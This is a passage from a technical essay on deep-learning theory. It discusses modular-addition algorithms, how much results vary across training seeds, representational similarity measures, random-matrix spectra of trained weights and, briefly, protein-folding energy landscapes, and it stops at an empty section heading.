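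McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these variants are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number below 15. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer approximately, and a few together identify it. They predict that the number of features needed by deeper networks, or those with trainable embeddings, grows only logarithmically with $P$. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied fits this prediction, since it used five frequencies, whereas the network with $P = 23$ used all 11.

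The two claims are compatible if they describe the network at different levels. Predicting which input pairs give the weakest signal requires knowing whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza, but the shared algorithm may be enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs.

| Property | Does it repeat across seeds? | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Most units respond to one frequency | Yes, in the architectures studied | Symmetry of the task and training |
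| Order in which frequencies appear | Yes, if their strengths differ enough | Representation of the numbers |
| Which frequency a given unit has | No | Initial weights |
| Clock or Pizza | Depends on the setup | Width and attention strength, among other things |

### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of reversible operations that one can combine. The rotations and reflections of a triangle form another, where the order of operations matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine elements of various groups. The networks consistently used an algorithm based on irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the operations. For modular addition, these are the rotations at each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues could characterize the whole family of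 possible mechanisms, but which ones a network learned, and in what order, appeared arbitrary.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) derives the order in which two-layer networks learn representations when they combine a sequence of $k$ elements. If all the representations are equally strong in the input, the network learns those with smaller matrices first. For real representations, the advantage of size 1 over size 2 is a factor of $2^{(k-1)/2}$, which is 1.4 for two elements and 4 for five. The small advantage for two elements may explain why Chughtai and colleagues, who studied that case, saw no clear order. The proof requires tiny initial weights and no exact ties, and it assumes that units stay aligned with a representation once they have learned it.

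Modular addition also shows a limit of width. For addition modulo 113, two-layer networks need about 336 hidden units to learn sums of two numbers exactly, but more than 300,000 for sums of ten. A recurrent network, which adds one number at a time, could compute these sums with a width that doesn't grow with the number of terms. Marchetti and colleagues constructed such a network by hand and found some evidence that trained ones resemble it, but they did not prove that gradient descent finds it.

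### How far the case can stand for language

Some of the algorithm also appears in language models. Kunin and colleagues cite two studies (Zhou et al., 2024; Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) that found Fourier features in pretrained models doing arithmetic. But arithmetic has the same kind of symmetry as the toy task, so we can infer little from these findings about the rest of language. Replacing every word in a sentence with the next one in the dictionary doesn't change the meaning predictably, and we know of no symmetry that would let us list the features a language model could learn.

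The toy task also has only 12,769 inputs, and a single algorithm solves all of them. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more mechanisms and larger ones, and that their own progress measures apply only to small networks on this task. Simon and colleagues expect a general theory of deep learning to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, so failure on modular addition would be only weak evidence against a theory of large models. Success would also be weak evidence for such a theory, because it would depend largely on the task's symmetry.

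Marchetti and colleagues suggest approaching language in stages. The next stage would include operations that can't be undone, such as resetting a counter, and a later one would use formal grammars, whose rules can apply inside one another. A theory of these tasks would have to explain how a network learns recursive rules. Group representations would no longer be enough to list the network's possible features.

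## Which properties repeat from one training run to the next

Researchers can train the same model many times with different seeds and compare the results, even without a list of the features the network could learn. Because an infinite-width theory doesn't include the seed, it can predict the value of a property that repeats in every run, but only the probabilities of the possible values of one that varies.

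A quantity self-averages if its relative variance between runs vanishes as the system grows. Most experiments compare seeds at only one size or a few, so they test something weaker, which is whether a property repeats at those sizes. The answer can differ for each of these four kinds of quantity:

- the average loss or error over many inputs
- the output on one particular input
- whether the network has a given ability or follows a given rule
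- which features the network has learned, after relabelling the units to match as well as possible

### Average error and single answers

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

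Most of this variation came from the limited size of the test set. When Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points, or about 0.6% of the average error rate.

Single images were much less predictable. For example, 36% of the runs classified one test image correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. If these two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. To see why this makes the average stable, let $e_x$ be 1 if a run gets image $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The variance of the average error $E$ between seeds is then

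$$\mathrm{Var}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(e_x,e_{x'})\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two randomly chosen images. If a mistake on one image says almost nothing about mistakes on others, this is close to zero. The average error repeats because it averages over many inputs, so its stability isn't evidence that the network's units are interchangeable.

For problems with two classes, Jordan predicted how much the error on a finite test set varies between runs. The prediction assumes that among images that a share $q$ of runs put in class A, a share $q$ really belong to A. Such an image has an expected error rate of $2q(1-q)$, and the variance of its error between runs is half that, $q(1-q)$. If errors on the $M$ test images are independent, the variance of the test error is about $E/(2M)$, where $E$ is the average error rate. For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard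 deviation would be 0.16 percentage points. Across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, this formula closely matched the measured variation.

These results hold for long, stable training. After only 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the runs differed in real quality, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each. The estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so a larger model isn't always more repeatable.

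van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds of the same size. The main transitions in the statistics of the weights also came at similar times. In the 160-million-parameter models, for instance, the second transition came after about 18,000 steps, give or take 800.

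Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, were exceptions. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped. Their weight statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before that, but these statistics did not reliably predict final accuracy until at least step 120,000 of 143,000.

Even runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to multiple-choice questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally popular options, two runs that agreed this much would give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, after only 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer then, so close agreement between runs doesn't show that they have learned much.

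In the infinite-width limit with output scale $s = 1/n$, every seed gives the same output. Real networks trained from different seeds disagree, so either they are still far from this limit or it doesn't describe them. Jordan also confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement as changing the whole seed, although this depended on the length of training. Single answers are therefore erratic, like the paths of Weaver's billiard balls, even though their average is orderly.

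### Rules and abilities

The average error varies more between training runs when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 percentage points on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a much larger effect in language. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On the standard test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

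The diagnostic test included pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first doesn't imply the second, but a model that treats sentences with the same words as equivalent will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The models scored nearly the same on the standard test because both shortcuts and real syntax give the right answer for many ordinary sentences.

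Some diagnostic results did repeat. On pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", where the first sentence is passive, all 100 runs scored between 0% and 4%. Testing a model on unusual inputs therefore doesn't always reveal differences between seeds.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues divided the 100 models into those that used syntax fairly successfully and those that relied on shared words. The two groups lay in separate basins of the loss, which are low-loss regions of weight space with higher loss between them. The training data don't determine which of the two basins a run ends in.

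An all-or-nothing ability has a simple condition for self-averaging. Let $Q$ be 1 if a run acquires the ability and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the probability of acquiring it. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{(\mathbb{E}[Q])^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If a training run produces an ability with probability $p$, the relative variance of that outcome across runs (its variance divided by its squared mean) is $(1-p)/p$. This is 1 for $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 for $p = 0.99$. The ability self-averages only if $p$ approaches 1 as the model grows.

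In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

When the scores of training runs form two clusters, a gradual improvement can look sudden. Suppose failed runs score 5%, successful ones score 90%, and a slightly larger model raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. The average score rises only from 43% to 52%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see an ability appear abruptly. The addition experiments also had a real threshold, because no run with fewer than three layers generalized well.

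Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 language models with random weights and continued training 80 times for each mixture of data, rather than repeating all of pretraining. When exam questions made up a tenth of the data, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter model formed two clusters. Runs in the lower cluster scored near 0% because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers, while those in the upper cluster scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored around or above that level, so $p$ appears to approach 1 for this ability.

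A grammar task showed the opposite trend. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules equally well. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which turns "The dog that can swim does bark" into "Does the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?" When 90% of the other training sentences favored the correct rule, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models followed one rule more consistently but varied more in which rule they followed.

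The clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam questions and on the grammar test, so they didn't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. The ordinary pretraining loss had a single, nearly symmetric peak across runs. This loss can be almost the same in every run when the training data rarely require the ability being tested, and in the grammar task the training questions didn't favor either rule.

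### Matching features between runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in models trained from five seeds. They recorded each neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and, in each of the other models, found the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They averaged these correlations and subtracted a baseline, which they calculated by matching the neuron to random mixtures of neurons instead. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, but noted that no principled threshold exists.

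In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and about 4% in GPT2-small. Each neuron could match any neuron in another model, so a different ordering of the same neurons can't explain these low numbers.

The universal neurons usually had clear roles. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Few individual neurons had close counterparts in other runs, but the mix of roles at each depth was similar in all five GPT2-medium models. Neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of tokens became more common after the middle layers, until neurons that lower such probabilities predominated near the end.

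A feature can be a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron, so researchers also compare directions. Many find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed on the same layer of the same language model. After matching the two dictionaries as closely as possible, they found that the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B and 42% for Pythia 160M.

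Each comparison used only one language model, so this result doesn't show that language models learn different features from different seeds. It does show how unreliable a comparison between models could be. If two separately trained models shared 30% of their dictionary features, differences between the autoencoders alone could account for the other 70%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap depended on the type of autoencoder, and that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily recur.

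### Similar geometry from different features

Two networks can agree on how similar every pair of inputs is even if their units respond to different things. Suppose that one network has two units with uncorrelated responses $u_1$ and $u_2$ of equal variance, and another has units that respond with $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$. For any two inputs,

$$\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(u_1'+u_2') + \tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(u_1'-u_2') = u_1u_1' + u_2u_2',$$

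so the two networks have exactly the same kernel. But each unit has a correlation of at most 0.71 with any unit in the other network. If we mix 1,000 units at random in the same way, the best match is typically only about 0.1. The weights of the next layer can undo the mixing, so both networks can also compute the same function. The second network still represents $u_1$, as a direction instead of a single unit.

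In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one processes text and another images. They argued that pictures and descriptions reflect the same underlying facts, so models that predict either one well should approach a common statistical model of reality. In their measurements, more capable models had more similar representations.

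Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures rise with size even when there is nothing in common to detect. One of these, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' tables of similarities among the same $P$ inputs. If $K^A$ and $K^B$ are the tables after centering, its usual form is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{\mu\nu}K^A_{\mu\nu}K^B_{\mu\nu}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\mu\nu}(K^A_{\mu\nu})^2\;\sum_{\mu\nu}(K^B_{\mu\nu})^2}}.$$

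A rough calculation gives a similarity score of $n/(n+P)$ for two unrelated representations of $P$ inputs, each with $n$ independent coordinates of equal variance. With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.09 at width $n = 100$ and 0.8 at width $n = 4{,}000$. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best match between the deeper networks is higher by chance alone.

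To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that they no longer corresponded to the other's. They repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data typically gave. After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbors remained, even between text and image models, but the distances between neighbors did not converge.

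Other measures follow the same pattern. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), three global measures largely lost their upward trend after the correction, while three neighborhood measures kept it. But agreement about neighbors is a weak condition. Points at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line have the same nearest neighbors as points at 0, 1, 10 and 100, despite very different spacing. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a claim of the strongest kind of agreement, but that the evidence for it comes from neighbor overlap, one of the weakest kinds.

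Simon and colleagues cite shared representations as part of their evidence that a general theory of deep learning is possible. Agreement between models on which inputs are neighbors supports some common coarse description, but it doesn't show that the models share individual features. Similar geometry can also arise without learning, since very wide untrained networks with the same architecture already have nearly identical kernels.

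### Seed dependence and organization

| Quantity | Does it repeat across seeds? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on familiar data | Yes, if training is stable | Standard deviation of 0.033 points (Jordan); 2 outliers in 50 language models (van der Wal and colleagues) |
| Answer to one input | Depends on the input | 36% of runs correct on one image (Jordan); agreement of about 0.5 between language models (van der Wal and colleagues) |
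| Use of a grammatical rule | Sometimes | 0–66% on swapped subjects and objects, but 0–4% on passives (McCoy and colleagues) |
| Presence of an ability | Depends on model size and data | Two clusters at some sizes and one at others (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Individual neurons, after relabelling | Rarely | About 1–4% have close counterparts (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Mix of neuron roles at each depth | Yes, in the models compared | Same pattern in five GPT2-medium models (Gurnee and colleagues) |
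| Geometry, compared across different models | Neighbors partly, distances much less | Scores corrected for width and depth (Gröger and colleagues) |

Premise 3 is that feature learning makes the differences between units matter. How a network is organized and how much it depends on the seed are separate properties, so neither variation nor repetition between seeds is evidence about this premise. For example, an untrained network's output can vary from seed to seed even though its units have no special roles.

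Organized structure can also recur in every run. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Tigges and colleagues (2024), as cited by van der Wal and colleagues, found that these heads and several other circuits appeared at a similar stage of training in Pythia models, regardless of size. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared the internal structure of four small models trained from different seeds. All four had the same large-scale layout, including a region the paper calls the "spacing fin", although this region didn't develop the same way in every model.

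The evidence on differences between individual units mostly counts against premise 3 for average performance. Only about 1% of the neurons in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had close counterparts in other seeds, but models of that size had similar accuracy across seeds. Good average performance therefore doesn't require one particular set of neurons, though it might still require a particular set of features, which different runs could spread over their neurons in different ways.

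Comparing seeds can't settle questions about differences in kind, so researchers have to intervene on the network. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons through the training of five models and found that more than 80% of the universal ones stayed universal at later stages. Removing the universal neurons significantly increased the loss. This supports premise 3 if removing an equal number of ordinary neurons from the same layers increases the loss less.

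## What the spectra of trained weight matrices show

Researchers can also look for learned structure in the weights alone, without running the network on data as they do when they compare neurons between runs or remove them. Training starts from random weights, and random matrix theory predicts the statistics of large random matrices very accurately, so a clear departure from its predictions is a sign that training changed the weights.

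### The spectrum of random weights

Let $W$ be the matrix of weights between two layers, with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N\geq M$. Any such matrix can be written as $W = USV^\top$, which splits its effect on an input into three steps. First $V^\top$ rotates the input, then $S$ stretches each of $M$ directions by its own factor, and finally $U$ rotates the result. The factors are the singular values of $W$, and the directions are its singular vectors. The correlation matrix

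$$X = \frac1N W^\top W$$

has eigenvalues $\lambda_k = s_k^2/N$, where $s_k$ is the $k$-th singular value. Its spectrum therefore describes how strongly the layer amplifies different directions. (The spectra that determine scaling exponents belong to kernels and data, not to weights.)

Suppose the entries of $W$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Each diagonal entry of $X$ is an average of $N$ squares, so it is close to $\sigma^2$. Each off-diagonal entry is an average of $N$ products with random signs, so it is only about $\sigma^2/\sqrt N$. But each row has about $M$ of these small entries, and their combined size is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{M/N}$, which doesn't shrink if $M$ and $N$ grow together. The eigenvalues therefore spread out, and for large matrices they follow the Marchenko-Pastur law:

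$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{N}{M}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\Big(1\pm\sqrt{M/N}\Big)^2.$$

For an untrained matrix with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the aspect ratio $M/N$ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. All the eigenvalues then lie between $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times the variance, so the largest is nine times the smallest.

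This spectrum self-averages over the entries of the matrix, so one large random matrix is enough to reproduce the curve. At this size, the largest eigenvalue is typically within about 0.01 of the upper edge. Huang and Deng point out that the law holds rigorously only when the underlying entries are independent and identically distributed, so for trained weights it serves as a baseline for comparison.

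### When a learned direction becomes visible

The simplest change that training can make is to strengthen the response to one direction. This adds a matrix of rank one to $W$, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Let $\delta^2$ be the sum of its squared entries, and let $\sigma = 1$. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard result that an eigenvalue leaves the bulk only if $\delta^2 > \sqrt{NM}$. It then lies at

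$$\lambda_{\max} = \Big(\frac MN+\frac{\delta^2}{N}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{N}{\delta^2}\Big).$$

In the matrix with 4,000 rows, the squared random entries add up to about 4 million and the threshold is 2,000, so a learned direction with 0.05% of the total squared weight reaches the edge of the bulk. With $\delta^2 = 8{,}000$ the eigenvalue is 3.4, clearly outside the bulk, but with $\delta^2 = 1{,}000$ no eigenvalue lies outside it.

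The threshold roughly separates lazy training from feature learning. A weight of typical size 1 between two layers of 10,000 units changes by about 0.0001 in the lazy regime and by about 0.01 when the output scale is $1/n$. The threshold for $\delta$ here is 100, and if all these changes line up along one direction, $\delta$ is about 1 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared the lazy and rich regimes in networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer they examined most closely, the lazy network's spectrum had hardly changed during training, while the rich network had the greatest number of large singular values. But the lazy network still classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 52.7% for the rich network and 55.2% for one in between,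 so accuracy did not always rise with the number of large singular values.

The lazy network's layer had also learned something that didn't show in its spectrum. When Thamm and colleagues restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%. They could find traces of what lazy layers had learned by subtracting the initial weights from the final ones, but this requires having saved the initial weights.

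### From outliers to power-law tails

Martin and Mahoney examined many trained networks and found that older, smaller ones had spectra close to the random baseline. In one layer of LeNet5, a 1990s design for reading handwritten digits, most eigenvalues formed a random-looking bulk that ended near 3.5, with a few outliers as large as 25. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bulk had no clear edge and faded into a long tail. Martin and Mahoney fitted such tails with a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$. The number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ then falls as $\lambda^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so doubling $\lambda$ halves that number if $\alpha = 2$ and divides it by eight if $\alpha = 4$. Across 106 layers from image and language models, more than 80% of the fitted exponents were between 2 and 4.

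They arranged the spectra into five phases, plus a sixth that they regard as a sign of too much regularization:

| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko-Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues just beyond the upper edge |
| Bulk and spikes | A random bulk with separate outliers |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and a tail begins to form |
| Heavy-tailed | A power-law tail with no clear bulk edge |
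| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero |

The phase depends on how the network is trained as well as on the data. Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet with different batch sizes. As they cut the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectra of its fully connected layers changed gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. Smaller batches make each step noisier, and batches of 2 also give 250 times as many steps per pass through the data as batches of 500. The experiment therefore shows that heavier tails and higher accuracy can occur together, but not that the tails cause the accuracy or measure how much a network has learned.

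The step size can matter in the same way. For a single example, the gradient with respect to $W$ has rank one, so $\delta$ after the first step is proportional to the step size. In the matrix with 4,000 rows, a step with $\delta^2 = 1{,}000$ produces no outlier. Doubling the step size raises $\delta^2$ to 4,000 and produces an outlier at 2.5, though the example and direction are the same.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects the size of the change. On its first step, the widely used Adam optimizer moves nearly every weight by the same amount, however small its gradient. In this matrix, a first step of about 0.022 per weight would reach the threshold. The outlier would appear even if the example had the wrong label. This calculation explains single outliers but not a whole power-law tail, for which the batch-size experiment is better evidence.

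The spectrum of a weight matrix can have a heavy tail even if the weights are uncorrelated. Martin and Mahoney showed that the spectrum of AlexNet's last layer resembles that of a random matrix whose entries are independent but occasionally very large. They use such matrices to model strong correlations and don't claim that the trained weights have this distribution. One way to check where a trained matrix's tail comes from is to shuffle its entries. If the tail disappears, it came from the arrangement of the weights, but if it survives, a few very large weights could be responsible.

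### Does the exponent measure quality?

The tail exponent attracted attention mainly because it might help people choose between models without test data. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) cites Martin and colleagues (2021) and Yang and colleagues (2023) for the claim that heavy-tailed spectra can predict trends in the quality of leading models. Smaller exponents, down to about 2, are supposed to indicate better training.

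The exponents in Martin and Mahoney's first paper allow a rough check. The three fully connected layers of AlexNet average 2.52, and those of VGG19, a later image classifier, average 2.18. Thamm and colleagues list their accuracies on ImageNet as 56.5% and 72.4%, so this pair fits the claim. The ResNet family doesn't fit it so well:

| Network | Exponent of the last layer |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.34 |
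| ResNet-34 | 3.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 3.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 3.52 |

The deeper ResNets are more accurate, but their exponents are mostly higher. All of them have higher exponents than the last layer of VGG19 (2.07), although ResNet-152 is more accurate than VGG19. A single layer's exponent is therefore not a reliable guide to which network is better. These comparisons don't refute the claim, because the proposed measures of model quality combine many layers, and the last layers of these networks differ in shape, which can affect the fit.

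Two theories from 2025 are attempts to explain where the exponents come from. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) start from the statistical mechanics of a student and a teacher, replace the overlap between two weight vectors with an overlap between two matrices, and derive a formula for a layer's quality. They argue that $\alpha = 2$ is the ideal value and appears to mark a boundary between generalizing and overfitting, which would explain why more outliers can be worse.

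Martin and Hinrichs's theory is semi-empirical. To apply it to a large model, one measures each layer's spectrum and puts it into the formula, so the theory doesn't predict the spectrum from the data and the training method. In tests on a small three-layer network, they report excellent agreement with the theory's main assumptions. On large models, they found that $\alpha$ closely agreed with a second measure derived from the theory. Both measures come from the same spectrum, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of test accuracy would be.

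Hodgkinson and colleagues instead treat heavy tails as a case of universality, in which very different systems share statistical properties that depend on only a few global parameters. If they are right, researchers could predict the general shape of a network's spectrum without knowing what the network does. But that would also limit what they can learn from the spectrum, since networks trained for unrelated tasks could have the same one.

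### Are the tails really power laws?

Thamm and colleagues doubt that the spectra usually follow a power law. They tested eight layers, including the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19, and found a power law plausible in only two. For the six layers that both groups analyzed, their fitted exponents match Martin and Mahoney's to two decimal places. The groups disagree about how to judge the fit. Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with other candidate curves and reported the best one. Thamm and colleagues also tested whether data drawn from a true power law would often deviate from the fitted curve as much as the real spectrum does, and for most layers it would not.

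So the exponent is better understood as a rough summary of how fast a tail falls. It could still be useful for comparing models, but a theory that derives an exact power law would explain a property that most of these layers lack.

### Where the information is

Thamm and colleagues also argue that most of a trained matrix remains random. As one test, they measured the gaps between neighboring singular values. In a random matrix, singular values tend to avoid one another, and once the gaps $s$ are rescaled to have an average of 1, their distribution is approximately

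$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Every trained layer they tested was consistent with this formula. They also examined the singular vectors, whose entries should look Gaussian if the vectors are random. In most layers, only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly failed this test. They conclude that what image classifiers learn is concentrated in a few directions.

Passing the gap test doesn't show that a matrix contains no information, because many structured systems have the same gap statistics. Physicists first used the formula for the gaps to describe the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei, which follow physical laws and are not drawn at random. The results for the singular vectors are more direct evidence, but they come from networks that classify images.

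In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found a less consistent pattern in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama. Some kinds of matrix had many outliers, especially the query matrices, which help determine which tokens an attention layer draws on. Others, such as the matrices that pass on the attention layer's output, stayed close to the random baseline.

To see whether the outliers reflected the data, Staats and colleagues compared the singular vectors with the main directions in which each layer's inputs vary. In one BERT matrix with 768 input dimensions, the vectors at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with one of these directions. The largest overlap for a random vector would be only about 0.1. The smallest singular values can therefore carry learned information as well as the largest. In a non-square matrix with an aspect ratio of 0.25,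 for example, random weights amplify every direction by at least a third of the maximum, so training can also encode information by shrinking a direction below that level.

They then set a tenth of the singular values to zero at a time. Removing the largest tenth from Pythia did the most damage in every kind of matrix, but in two kinds, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths. In BERT, removing the smallest values before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions had almost no effect on the final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply.

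Such tests show what a network relies on, which is not always something it has learned. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier whose first two layers kept their random starting weights while the later layers trained. It reached 46% accuracy, and a fully trained version reached 53.5%. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers of both networks. The fully trained network still scored about 50%, but the other fell to random guessing. Its later layers had adapted to the specific random weights in the first two, even though those weights contained nothing learned.

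### The same spectrum without the function

The spectrum of a trained weight matrix does not determine what the layer does. Suppose we keep every singular value in $S$ of a trained matrix $W = USV^\top$, but replace $U$ and $V$ with random rotations. The spectrum stays exactly the same, including every outlier and the exponent of any tail, but the layer now amplifies the wrong input directions and maps them to the wrong output directions.

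For a square layer of 512 units, specifying $W$ takes 262,144 numbers. The singular values are 512 of these, or about 0.2%, and the other 261,632 describe the two rotations. Some of the information in the rotations doesn't affect the network's function, since renumbering the units changes the singular vectors but not the function. But the next layer generally can't undo an arbitrary rotation, because each unit applies its nonlinear function separately.

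The hidden-direction task shows how much is lost. Suppose a wide network with 100 inputs has weights with variance 25 along the learned direction $u$ and 1 in every other direction. Its spectrum has a bulk near 1 and one outlier near 25. The rotation keeps the outlier but moves it to a random direction $u'$, whose overlap with $u$ is typically about 0.1. The correct answer depends on $(u\cdot x)^2$, but the network is now set up to compute $(u'\cdot x)^2$, and the correlation between the two is about $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

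Conversely, a network can learn everything and still have an unremarkable spectrum. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that perfectly copies a teacher with random weights. Each student unit takes on the role of a particular teacher unit, but the student's weights match random-matrix predictions because the teacher's do.

An outlier can therefore indicate that a layer is organized, but not how, and a layer without outliers may still be organized. To learn what an outlying direction represents, researchers need its singular vectors and the inputs that activate it.

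## Protein folding as a statistical theory of an organized system

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into one specific three-dimensional structure, its native state. The sequence determines the structure, and most random sequences don't fold reliably, so Weaver would have called a protein organized. But since the 1980s physicists have used a statistical theory to explain how proteins fold, treating most of the interactions within the chain as random. This theory is the best precedent for applying averages to a system with specific structure.

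The statistical theory of protein folding, known as energy landscape theory, grew out of a puzzle that Cyrus Levinthal posed in the 1960s. If each of 100 amino acids could take only two positions, the chain would have about $10^{30}$ possible shapes. Trying them all at one per picosecond would take more than ten billion years, but real proteins often fold in less than a second.

### Frustration

Levinthal's calculation assumes that the chain searches at random, with every shape equally likely. In reality, shapes with lower energy are more likely. Whether this helps the chain fold depends on frustration, which is conflict between interactions that can't all be satisfied at once. For example, bringing together two amino acids that attract each other also brings their neighbors together, and the neighbors may be a poor match.

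In *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues compare two model chains, each made of 27 beads of two types. A contact has energy −3 between beads of the same type and −1 between beads of different types. The most compact shapes have 28 contacts.

The first sequence can make all 28 contacts strong, for a total energy of −84. Its other low-energy shapes are similar to this one, such as a shape at −78 that shares 26 of the 28 contacts. Even the best shape of the second sequence has four weak contacts, so its lowest energy is −76, and another shape at −72 shares only 9 contacts with the best one. The first sequence folds well, while the second gets trapped in wrong shapes and has to break most of its contacts before it can refold.

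### The random energy model

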